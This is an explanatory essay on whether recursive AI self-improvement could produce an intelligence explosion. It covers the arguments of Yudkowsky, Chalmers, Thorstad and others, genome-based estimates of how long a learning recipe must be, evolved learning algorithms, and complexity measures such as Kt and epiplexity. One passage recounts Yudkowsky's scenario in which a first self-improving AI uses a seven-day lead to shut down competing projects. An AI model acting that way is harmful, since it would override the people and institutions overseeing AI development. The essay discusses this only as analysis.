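- If k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, there is an explosion.

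For the fizzle, he imagined that work w returns only log(w). With logarithms to base 2, a million units of work return about 20 units. Adding those 20 units to the million raises the next return by only about 0.00003 units.

His idea of self-improvement is deliberately broad. An AI, or a whole population of AIs, might rewrite its own code, write a successor, build a better chip factory or earn money to rent more servers. Some of these don't need a new algorithm, and none needs a short one. He dismissed Mahoney's bound because a machine needn't raise its own Kolmogorov complexity to do something important.

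He also thought Good had assumed far more than necessary, since a machine needn't outdo people at everything to start an explosion. Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, over something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers search much more intelligently but have tried far fewer designs. A program that searched less intelligently than engineers might still start an explosion if it tried more designs than they can and searched more efficiently than evolution does. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas in evolution the intelligence of *Homo erectus* couldn't guide the next mutations.

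Chalmers likewise noted that the process could in principle begin below human level, with Schmidhuber's Gödel machines as a theoretical example. But Yudkowsky accepted that the threshold may be higher. A mouse that tried to redesign mouse brains would probably do no better than chance, and an AI may be similarly useless at designing AI until it can do real computer science.

### Must the system understand its own design?

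Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set a more demanding requirement in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). Their "one absolute prerequisite" is an AGI smart enough to understand its own design, so one that could only do housework wouldn't be enough. They argue that the explosion begins when an AGI is good enough to work in a lab that develops AGI, because until then progress is limited by how fast and how deeply people can think.

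They thought an AGI would meet this requirement almost automatically. By definition, an AGI has every kind of intellectual ability that people have, and some people would understand how it works, so a good enough AGI would too. But this holds only if some people do understand the design. Engineers who copied a brain or trained a large neural network might know every step of the process and still not know how the finished system thinks.

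An AGI may not even need to understand its own intelligence to improve it. Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, argued that designing a machine with greater than human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain by brute force and study it afterwards, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might take routes quite unlike human intelligence. An AGI could similarly improve the process that produced it, by making training more efficient or by testing many variants and keeping the best, which would require knowing which changes help but not always why they do.

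The requirement doesn't make a simple algorithm necessary either. A short design would be easier to understand, but teams of programmers already maintain software that none of them understands as a whole. Copies of an AGI could divide the work in the same way. Loosemore and Goertzel regarded copying as one of the most important mechanisms in an explosion, because each new human expert takes decades to train, while one expert AGI could be copied into a whole community of experts at once. They warned that progress would start more slowly if every copy needed a supercomputer, because people could perhaps build hundreds of those in a couple of years, but not a million.

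If the software proved too complicated to improve, they added, the AGI could develop faster hardware instead. They were interested in a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human level, and they allowed that all of it could come from extra speed, with no improvement to the algorithm. An AGI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person might go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

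Chalmers had a similar fallback. He imagined a being about 160 million times as fast as the whole Manhattan Project, able to achieve in one second what its scientists achieved in five years. He thought that speed and large numbers of AIs might together bring something very close to AI++ even if people were already near the best possible algorithms. But this conclusion is weaker than Good's, because it describes a single large jump in speed, and an explosion would require the faster machines to keep finding ways to make even faster ones.

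### Where a short algorithm does come in

Simple algorithms appear in this literature mostly in scenarios where one project suddenly gets far ahead. In one of Yudkowsky's two extreme scenarios, the first AI passes k = 1 because of "a basic algorithmic improvement" that its makers haven't shared with any other project. It then improves so fast that a seven-day lead is enough for it to shut down its competitors. He thought something like this was more likely than the opposite extreme, in which many similar AIs trade improvements and none gets far ahead. That second scenario is also an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't begin with a secret algorithm.

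Even in the first, the improvement changes an existing system and needn't make the whole program short. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting one project to pull ahead was also different. He expected returns on reinvestment to be so large that the first project to pass the threshold would be too far ahead to catch before any other project passed it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer to the picture that Kruel attacked. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) identifies five routes in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) by which progress could suddenly become easy. In one, a clever software insight produces AI in a single leap. Thorstad accepted that this is possible but objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for it. Some of the other routes involve better hardware or more training data. Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence is another scenario with a fairly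 simple algorithm.

Loosemore and Goertzel rejected the idea that a lone inventor would build the first AGI. They thought one person was unlikely to outpace teams, and a team was unlikely to keep such a long and difficult project secret. They defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, but agreed with Hanson and Kruel that nobody is likely to stumble on one alone.

### A research operation that improves itself

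In the version of the argument that depends least on a short algorithm, what improves is a whole research operation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, starts from AI that can speed up research and argues that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

Imagine a company with a large AI model, millions of lines of code, several buildings full of chips and a thousand employees. The model suggests 200 changes to the training code. Automated tests and a few engineers reject all but four, which together make training 5% cheaper. The company spends the savings on training a better model, which suggests more changes that work. Meanwhile, employees use the model to design chips, find errors in the training data and plan experiments.

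In Chalmers's argument, AI₁ could be the whole company this year and AI₂ the same company next year. Most of the code, chips and staff would stay the same, and a full description of the company would be extremely long. The argument depends on whether a company that is 10% better at AI research can make itself another 10% better in the same time or less. Yudkowsky's definitions also allow the self-improver to be a company, since his "agencies" include well-coordinated groups.

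Mahoney's bound on closed systems doesn't apply to such a company, because the company keeps taking in new data, money and people. It also doesn't need a seed program good enough to continue alone. People can do nearly all the work in the first rounds, and AI can take over a little more each time.

An account that includes everything that contributes to progress also has to include the things that can delay it. A program that only had to rewrite itself might do so several times a day, but a company may wait months for a training run and years for a chip factory. Like the late neutrons in the Chicago pile, these delays don't stop the growth, but they can slow it enough to give other companies and governments time to react.

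### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad granted that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objected to the hypothesis that AI will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thought such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence.

He gave four further reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Another is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If the imaginary company could speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit but not the remaining tenth, it would never be more than ten times as fast. A third is that there are physical limits.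 The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

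Thorstad then examined the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, but he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answered that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same ratio holds over many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's computers couldn't design anything.

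These criticisms seem right. One example from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about dozens of generations of machines, and Chalmers said he had no knockdown argument.

But Thorstad's reasons don't show that proportionality fails early enough to prevent an explosion. Twenty generations of 10% improvement would make the last system 6.7 times as capable as the first, even if progress then stopped. Thorstad accepted that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. Loosemore and Goertzel would have counted a hundred-year rise to 1,000 times human level as an explosion of sorts, and that requires only about 7% growth a year.

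They also partly answered the objection about bottlenecks. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long, so more scientists would probably speed up research today. With millions of AI scientists, laboratories might well start complaining about slow experiments instead, though some of those scientists would presumably work on making experiments faster.

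Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means that a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, and an 800-point lead means that it is a hundred times. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. Because of this problem with measures, which Chalmers had pointed out, linear gains in Elo are poor evidence that ability itself grows slowly.

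The difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious problem. Yudkowsky replied that all human progress has come from brains that nobody could enlarge, speed up or redesign, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to become a better researcher. Thorstad answered that ideas run out because of the nature of the problems, whoever is working on them. Both points can be true, in which case the outcome depends on whether researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

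Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how large the gap between the two can be. From 1971 to 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. If the number doubled every two years, it grew about three-millionfold in that time. If that growth had made each researcher just 18 times as productive, the industry could have kept up the pace without hiring more researchers. Faster chips alone didn't make human researchers that much more productive. An AI that runs on the chips it helps to design might gain more from them, but neither the Turing example nor the history of transistors can show that it would.

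## How long a recipe for a learning system has to be

A short recipe would make it easier for a small group to build the first self-improving machine, though an intelligence explosion may not need one. Most attempts to estimate how short the recipe could be start with the human genome, the only one that has produced a learner as capable as a person. More recently, programmers have cut the code that trains a language model to a few hundred lines, and researchers have used computers to search for learning algorithms, starting from very simple parts.

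### Counting the genome

The human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs long. Each pair can be one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This covers the whole body, not just the brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the figure was much smaller. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he wrote that the genome's 800 million bytes contain only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The rest is repetition, including one sequence, Alu, that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. By 2010 his estimate had risen to about 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain and said those 25 million bytes were equivalent to a million lines of code.

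Kurzweil called this compression lossless, which is doubtful. Copies of Alu have picked up different mutations over millions of years, and a lossless file has to record every difference. But a recipe for a brain can leave out mutations that do nothing, so his 50 million bytes are best read as a guess at how much of the genome matters.

In the appendix to his book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen asks whether there is a simple algorithm for intelligence, starting from the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their DNA differs at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so he assumes half for the sake of argument. That leaves 125 million bits, about 16 megabytes. English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles.

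Nielsen's figure is for a list of changes to the chimpanzee genome, which can't be used without that genome. He acknowledged that the key to intelligence might lie in what humans and chimpanzees share, though he guessed that it didn't. He also counted only the letters that differ, not their positions. If the differences were scattered singly, listing their positions would take about another 750 million bits. But most of the differences may be unimportant fine-tuning, in which case 125 million bits is far too many.

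### Rules for wiring a brain

The brain that grows from this recipe takes far more bits to describe. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimated that the human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

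A tiny animal's genome is large enough to store its full neural wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome could store that table more than 2,000 times. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so it can contain only general rules for wiring. A rule can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although a grid is not an interesting network.

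An experiment from 2000 suggests that different parts of the cortex share some of their rules. A team led by Mriganka Sur rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part then developed a map of direction-sensitive neurons much like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights flashed from different directions. Nielsen noted that these tests covered only very crude vision.

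The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought there were no such common principles. The brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, so he concluded that "the trick is that there is no trick". Nielsen replied that different regions could still follow from the same principles, as the motions of comets and planets all follow from gravity. The size of the genome also limits how complicated the design of each region can be. If 25 megabytes had to describe 400 regions with nothing in common, each would get about 60 kilobytes. So intelligence could consist of many separate mechanisms, as Hanson also believes, and still have a recipe that fits on a CD.

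Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, so he didn't regard the genome as a recipe for a blank, general-purpose learner. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. On this view, much of the genome's limited space holds the results of natural selection among quadrillions of animals, which let each new animal learn quickly. A longer genome doesn't make an animal cleverer. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours.

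### Can a short recipe specify a working network?

Zador and his colleagues tested this idea on artificial neural networks, whose abilities depend on their weights, the numbers they learn in training. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. For any two neurons in the large network, the small one takes their labels and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats four steps:

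1. Train the large network on its task for a while.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation.
4. Start again from there.

The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 weights, and the small network that generated them had about 2,000. As soon as it had these weights, the large network got 94% of new digits right, compared with about 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. Compressing the weights 1,038-fold still gave 79%. For colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

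These recipes contained skill at a particular task more than a general ability to learn. A network generated for digits was slower to learn to recognise clothes than one that started with random weights. The first layers of a network generated for photographs helped it learn a new task, reading house numbers, but the last layers hindered it. Apart from its head start, a generated network learned from photographs no faster than one that started with random weights.

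*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the same idea to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. On both test tasks, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible. Among the directly trained networks, the weights within each module were less compressible for the easier task than for the harder one. The size of a trained network is therefore a poor guide to how much information its task requires, since some of that size comes from the training method.

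### Does the genome leave something out?

The biologist PZ Myers thought Kurzweil's whole calculation rested on a mistake. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and pieces of conditional logic that make cells respond to their surroundings, rather than a design for the brain. The brain then develops through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these.

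Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He had used the genome only to argue that a comparable system wouldn't need trillions of lines of code. Myers still disagreed, and in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) he described the genome as a seed of information that starts a process, and said that many interactions then add more information.

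Interactions during development can add hardly any Kolmogorov complexity if each step follows from the one before by fixed laws, for the same reason that a closed chain of programs can't add much. Any substantial addition has to come from chance, the surroundings, or the cell in which the genome starts.

Chance adds many bits of information to a brain's wiring, but those bits aren't part of its design, since identical twins' brains differ in many details and both work. The environment matters much more, because an adult has learned a language, a trade and thousands of faces that no genome describes. The genome can therefore limit the length of the recipe for a newborn learner, but not for an educated adult.

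The cell is harder to account for. It acts on the genome much as an interpreter runs a program, so a fair measure of the recipe's length has to include it. A fertilised egg has an intricate structure that the genome does not fully describe. But the egg's proteins come from instructions in the mother's genome, and the cells of worms, mice and people work in much the same way. It would be surprising if this shared machinery contained many megabytes of information specific to human brains. This is only a plausibility argument, because nobody has measured how much information an egg contains.

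*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) proposes that the genome is a compressed generative model of the organism, which evolution encodes and development decodes. A compressed file can be short even if nobody can work out what it produces by reading it. Kurzweil could then be right about the length of the recipe, and Myers could also be right that it is extremely hard to understand.

Myers's objection is strongest against the million lines of code. DNA runs on chemistry, so a computer that started from the genome's text would need a program to simulate that chemistry. The program might be fairly short, but it would be hopelessly slow. Programmers who skipped the simulation would have to write ordinary code to replace everything the chemistry does, and nobody knows how much that would take.

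### Code, weights and data

The recipe for a language model can be measured more directly, because people wrote it. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and then generates text with it. The program was 243 lines of Python according to his first announcement, which gu-log's *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (2026) reproduced. A day later, in *microgpt* (2026), Karpathy had shortened it to 200 lines.

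The file needs no outside machine-learning software. It imports only three of Python's standard modules, for files, mathematics and random numbers, as Julio pointed out in *Demystifying AI*. It contains the network, the method that works out how to adjust each weight, and the loops for training and for producing text, and Karpathy wrote that "everything else is just efficiency."

According to a summary on MarketNews, the model has 4,192 weights and trains in about a minute on a laptop, after which it generates plausible names. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next character, falls from about 3.3 to 2.37. A loss of 3.3 corresponds to guessing evenly among 27 symbols, and 2.37 to guessing evenly among about 11.

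At 40 characters a line, 200 lines take up about 8 kilobytes. The 4,192 weights, at Python's usual 64 bits each, take up about 34 kilobytes, so even this toy model is longer than its recipe. In a large model, a trillion weights at 16 bits each fill 2 terabytes, 250 million times the length of Karpathy's file. Such models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 4 bytes each, 15 trillion tokens would come to 60 terabytes.

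| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's program | 8 kilobytes |
| The weights that it learns | 34 kilobytes |
| Nielsen's estimate of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains | 16 megabytes |
| Kurzweil's 2010 estimate for the brain | 25 megabytes |
| The human genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes |
| A trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 terabytes |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes |
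| The human brain's connections, by Zador's estimate | 460 terabytes |

So people who call the algorithm simple and people who call the system complex can both be right, because they are talking about different rows. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random choices) + c

where the random choices include the starting weights and c is a constant. Anyone who has the code, the data and the random choices can run the training again and get the same weights. The code's share of this limit is tiny, so nearly all the complexity of the weights must come from the other terms. If one company ran Karpathy's file on names and another ran it on cooking recipes, they would get very different models from the same algorithm.

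The 2 terabytes are also only an upper limit on the complexity of the weights. Shuvaev's networks needed far fewer numbers than they contained. A program that teaches itself Go can have millions of weights, even though they come from little more than the rules and some random choices.

"Just efficiency" is accurate about the length of the program, but efficiency makes a huge difference to its running time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which is 9 × 10^25 operations for a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens. Plain Python might perform 10 million operations a second, so the 200-line program would need about 9 × 10^18 seconds, more than 20 times the age of the universe. Companies write a lot of extra code to do the same arithmetic on thousands of chips in a few months. They also train the finished model further to follow instructions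 and solve problems.

Nielsen doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI. He may have been wrong if "program" means only the learning code, because Karpathy's file contains the main learning method behind systems that can write software and discuss medicine. But the file contains no knowledge without its data, and training it on a list of names only lets it generate new names, so he may have been right about the finished system.

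Karpathy called the file the result of a decade-long obsession with simplifying such models, and other researchers took several decades to develop the ideas in it. Nielsen quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in a 1980s debate that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Even if a hundred such discoveries are needed, each could take up only a few lines of code.

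Karpathy's file is about 3,000 times shorter than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, but the models that such code trains need far more examples than a child does. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for several months to get that many. If he is right that innate wiring lets animals learn quickly, the genome's extra megabytes may let them learn from far less data, in which case the shortest recipe for a learner would not be the most useful one.

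### Computers that search for learning algorithms

People wrote Karpathy's 200 lines, but computers can also look for learning algorithms. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve complete ones from 65 basic mathematical operations, most of them no harder than high-school mathematics. Each candidate program has a part that sets up its memory, a part that makes predictions and a part that changes the memory after seeing the right answer. All three parts start out empty. The search then repeats a simple cycle:

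1. Choose ten programs at random from a population of between 100 and 1,000, and pick the one that performs best.
2. Copy it, and usually change the copy at random, for example by adding an instruction or altering a constant.
3. Add the copy to the population and delete the oldest program.

The main experiment ran 10,000 processes, each with its own population, for five days, which is about 137 years of work for a single processor core. At 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, the search covered roughly 9 to 43 trillion candidates.

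Of the programs generated at random, only about one in 10 million fit a simple linear formula to data better than the standard method did, even though the researchers had already restricted the operations and fixed the program's length. On a harder task, random search found nothing, but evolutionary search succeeded because it could keep small improvements and build on them.

One of the preliminary experiments shows when a learning algorithm is useful. The evolving programs had to reproduce the answers of "teachers", which were small neural networks with random weights. With a single teacher, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the code. With many tasks, each with different weights, copying no longer worked, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. The researchers had made backpropagation easier to find by allowing only the operations that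 such a network needs.

In the main experiment, programs could use nearly all the operations and had to distinguish between pairs of image categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. The best evolved program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer neural network. It also outperformed that network on three other sets of images. The program had evolved several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the input and combining weights from different stages of training.

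People still contributed a lot. They chose the three-part structure, supplied labelled images, wrote the loop that presents examples one at a time, and had the constants in the winning program tuned before the final test. The programs couldn't contain loops of their own, so each layer of a deep network would have had to evolve separately. The two-layer network was also a weak baseline, since much better image classifiers already existed in 2020.

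Other researchers have searched for algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They look for an update rule, which determines how the agent changes after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) searched for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* described attempts with minimal built-in structure as unsuccessful so far, so it searched only within a known family of algorithms. Its researchers then studied the function the search found and used what they learned to write a new algorithm as an explicit formula.

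In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind went further. Their update rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It starts with random weights, so its updates are useless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own game, learns using these updates. The researchers then calculate how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would affect the agents' performance, and adjust the weights to improve it. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning isn't set in advance, so that a use for them can be found during the search.

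This takes a lot of computing, because it has to trace the effect of each change through the agents' own learning. The team ran hundreds of agents in parallel and developed several memory-saving techniques. They discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games that weren't used to discover it. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games. DiscoRL, as they called the discovered method, matched or beat the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks. It improved with more games and greater variety, and it also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search. Some of the initially meaningless predictions came to signal upcoming large rewards.

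The result doesn't favour a very short recipe. The discovered rule is a network of learned weights, which takes longer to write down than the equations it competes with. People also designed most of what surrounds it. They chose the games and rewards, and they decided that agents would learn by reducing an error that the meta-network defines. It also isn't clear how much the result depends on this search method, because Goldie, Wang and colleagues found a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

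Neither project was recursive self-improvement. Real and colleagues mention earlier attempts to find self-improving programs, and say they dropped the requirement that programs improve themselves. DeepMind's finished rule can train new agents, but the search for a better rule still relies on a method people designed. Self-modifying coding agents are a more direct attempt to have the product of one search carry out the next.

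## What computing time adds without adding information

Evolving learning algorithms and discovering update rules take enormous amounts of computing, which Kolmogorov complexity (K) does not measure. If two programs are equally long and print the same answer, K does not distinguish between them, even if one takes a second and the other a trillion years. The complexity of a closed chain of programs can rise only with the logarithm of the number of generations, but later programs can still reach the same answers much sooner.

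### A Go player after one game and after many

Steven Byrnes answered @atroyn's argument by comparing AlphaZero after one game of Go against itself with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. Their source code differs only in about four characters that specify the number of games, so their Kolmogorov complexities are nearly equal. But anyone who wants to play a strong opponent today needs the second version, because the first would have to play the remaining games to become as strong.

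Self-play turns computing time into skill by repeating a short cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program uses these suggestions to look ahead, which gives it a better choice of move than the network alone.
3. It plays a whole game against itself this way.
4. It adjusts the network's weights, so that the suggestions come closer to the moves it chose by looking ahead and the estimates come closer to the actual result.

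The next game starts with a slightly better network, which also makes looking ahead more effective. The only outside input is random numbers, which a generator with a short fixed seed could supply.

DeepMind published the figures for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in 2017. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, and it then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Writing the number 4.9 million takes 23 bits. A larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games, a number that takes 25 bits. (At the three-day run's speed, Byrnes's 10^20 games would take about 170 billion years, so his second player is imaginary.)

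Computing time during a game also improves play. The 40-day network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it picked moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used the same weights but had a few seconds per move to search. By the Elo formula, that gap corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version that searches.

Byrnes argued more broadly that an AI could draw many conclusions from what it already knows but has not yet done so. For example, telling a program the axioms of mathematics does not give it every theorem. A successor that draws these conclusions faster is better in a way that people care about, even if its predecessor would eventually have reached them too.

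### Levin's Kt and Bennett's logical depth

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds running time to length:

Kt(x) = min over p of [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

Here p is any program that prints x, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the score, so a program that takes a trillion years scores only about 65 bits more than one of the same length that takes a second.

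Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time because of how long it takes to search for a program. Levin search needs about 2^ℓ · t steps to find a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps, and 2^ℓ · t = 2^(ℓ + log₂ t). Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find x from scratch, and each additional bit of Kt doubles that work.

For self-improvement, the useful version is Kt(x | y), the Kt complexity of x for someone who already has y. Suppose that training a Go network takes 10^24 steps, and that the finished network needs 10^10 steps per move. Someone has a million positions and wants the network's move in each. If they have only the training code, they must run the training first, and the running time adds about 80 bits. If they have the weights, it adds about 53 bits. The 27-bit difference means about 100 million times less work. By ordinary Kolmogorov complexity,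 the weights save almost nothing, because the training code can reproduce them.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much computation it takes to produce an object. The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The s extra bits are allowed because the shortest program might be far slower than one a few bits longer.

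A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin tosses, whose shortest program just prints a string it already contains. The weights of a self-taught Go player are probably deep, because the training program is far shorter than the weights, and as far as anyone knows, any program about that short has to repeat most of the training to produce them.

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, a result he called the slow growth law. This law describes a closed self-improving program better than the bound on K does, because it allows depth to grow without limit given enough computing time. A closed chain of programs can't produce a trained network without doing the computation, but once one program has done it and stored the result, its successors don't have to repeat it.

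Like K, however, depth does not measure ability. The final state of a long, chaotic simulation may be very deep but useless. People also generally cannot prove that an object is deep, because someone might always find a short program that produces it quickly.

### Epiplexity

Neither K nor Kt captures how random a pseudorandom string looks to an observer who sees only the string. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a short random key, called the seed, into a long string. If the generator is good, no program of practical speed can distinguish the string from coin tosses without the seed. Yet K and Kt are both small for such a string, because the generator and seed reproduce it quickly.

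Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information relative to an observer with limited computing time. They wanted to explain, among other things, how AlphaZero could get megabytes of useful weights from a few simple rules. Take a random source of data X and a limit of T steps. Among all programs P that can give a probability to any possible data within that limit, choose the one that minimises

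|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help, since an outcome to which the program gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. If the best program is P*, then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can extract from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

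Suppose the data are a million bits long. A 100-bit program that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely for every bit needs a million bits to record the data, for a total of 1,000,100. A 50,000-bit program that has learned some patterns needs only 600,000 bits to record the data, for a total of 650,000. The second total is smaller, so the epiplexity is the length of the second program, 50,000 bits. If that program needs more than T steps, it is excluded, and with only these two candidates, the same data would have an epiplexity of 100 bits.

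Under these definitions, a deterministic program can create information. Finzi and colleagues proved that a good pseudorandom generator raises time-bounded entropy by nearly the length of its output minus the length of its seed. A 256-bit seed could become a million bits that look almost completely random to any fast program. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The added entropy doesn't help with self-improvement, because the epiplexity stays close to constant and a learner gets nothing from the output.

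Learnable structure is more interesting, and here the evidence comes from experiments with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers filled 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules:

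- Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns. The models learned it quickly, and there was little structure to learn.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The models made no progress.
- Rule 54 produces a mixture, including small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The models kept improving as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high.

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing. Running a closed system for longer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will produce anything worth learning, since one computation may produce rich structure while a nearly identical one produces noise.

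Rule 54 also suggests why a player trained by self-play has so many weights. With enough time, a model can apply the rule 48 times and get the exact answer from a very short program. If it must answer sooner, it has to learn shortcuts, such as how the travelling patterns move and what happens when they meet, which make its program longer but faster. In Go, the short exact program searches every line of play to the end, which no computer can do, so a player that must move within seconds needs many learned judgements.

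A predictor can need skills that the program that generated its data never used. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author may choose the murderer first and then write the clues, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues. In one experiment, they generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the model only part of the table. The generator just looked up each probability. The model learned to use the part it could see and estimate the rest from the sequence, and its epiplexity was higher than when it saw all or none of the table.

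The order of the data matters too. On a large collection of chess games, models that had to predict the moves from the final board extracted more structure than models that saw the moves first, but made worse predictions. A closed program could therefore learn more from the data it already has by reordering it.

Finzi and colleagues think it likely that a program's length sets no fixed limit on the epiplexity of its output. If so, the bound on Kolmogorov complexity has no equivalent for observers with limited time. They don't prove this, but they do prove, assuming certain cryptographic functions exist, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is very modest growth. The larger values come from measurements on neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much worse a model's predictions were during training than at the end,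 and typically gives estimates several times higher than the more rigorous method. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures will help with any particular task.

A program that learns from its own output also has its own code, which complicates matters. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of the simulated prices can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. A learner with time to run the code doesn't need shortcuts, but without that time, having the code may help very little, much as knowing the rules of Go helps little if you can't search the whole game. The gain from self-play depends on the learner not having enough time to run the code.

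### Does P ≠ NP rule out an explosion?

Computing time also limits which problems computers can solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts Euclid's fast method with questions that computers can settle in principle but often not in practice, such as whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution or whether White can force a win at chess on an n-by-n board. Every known method for answering these questions can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

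P is the class of problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, but most computer scientists think they differ.

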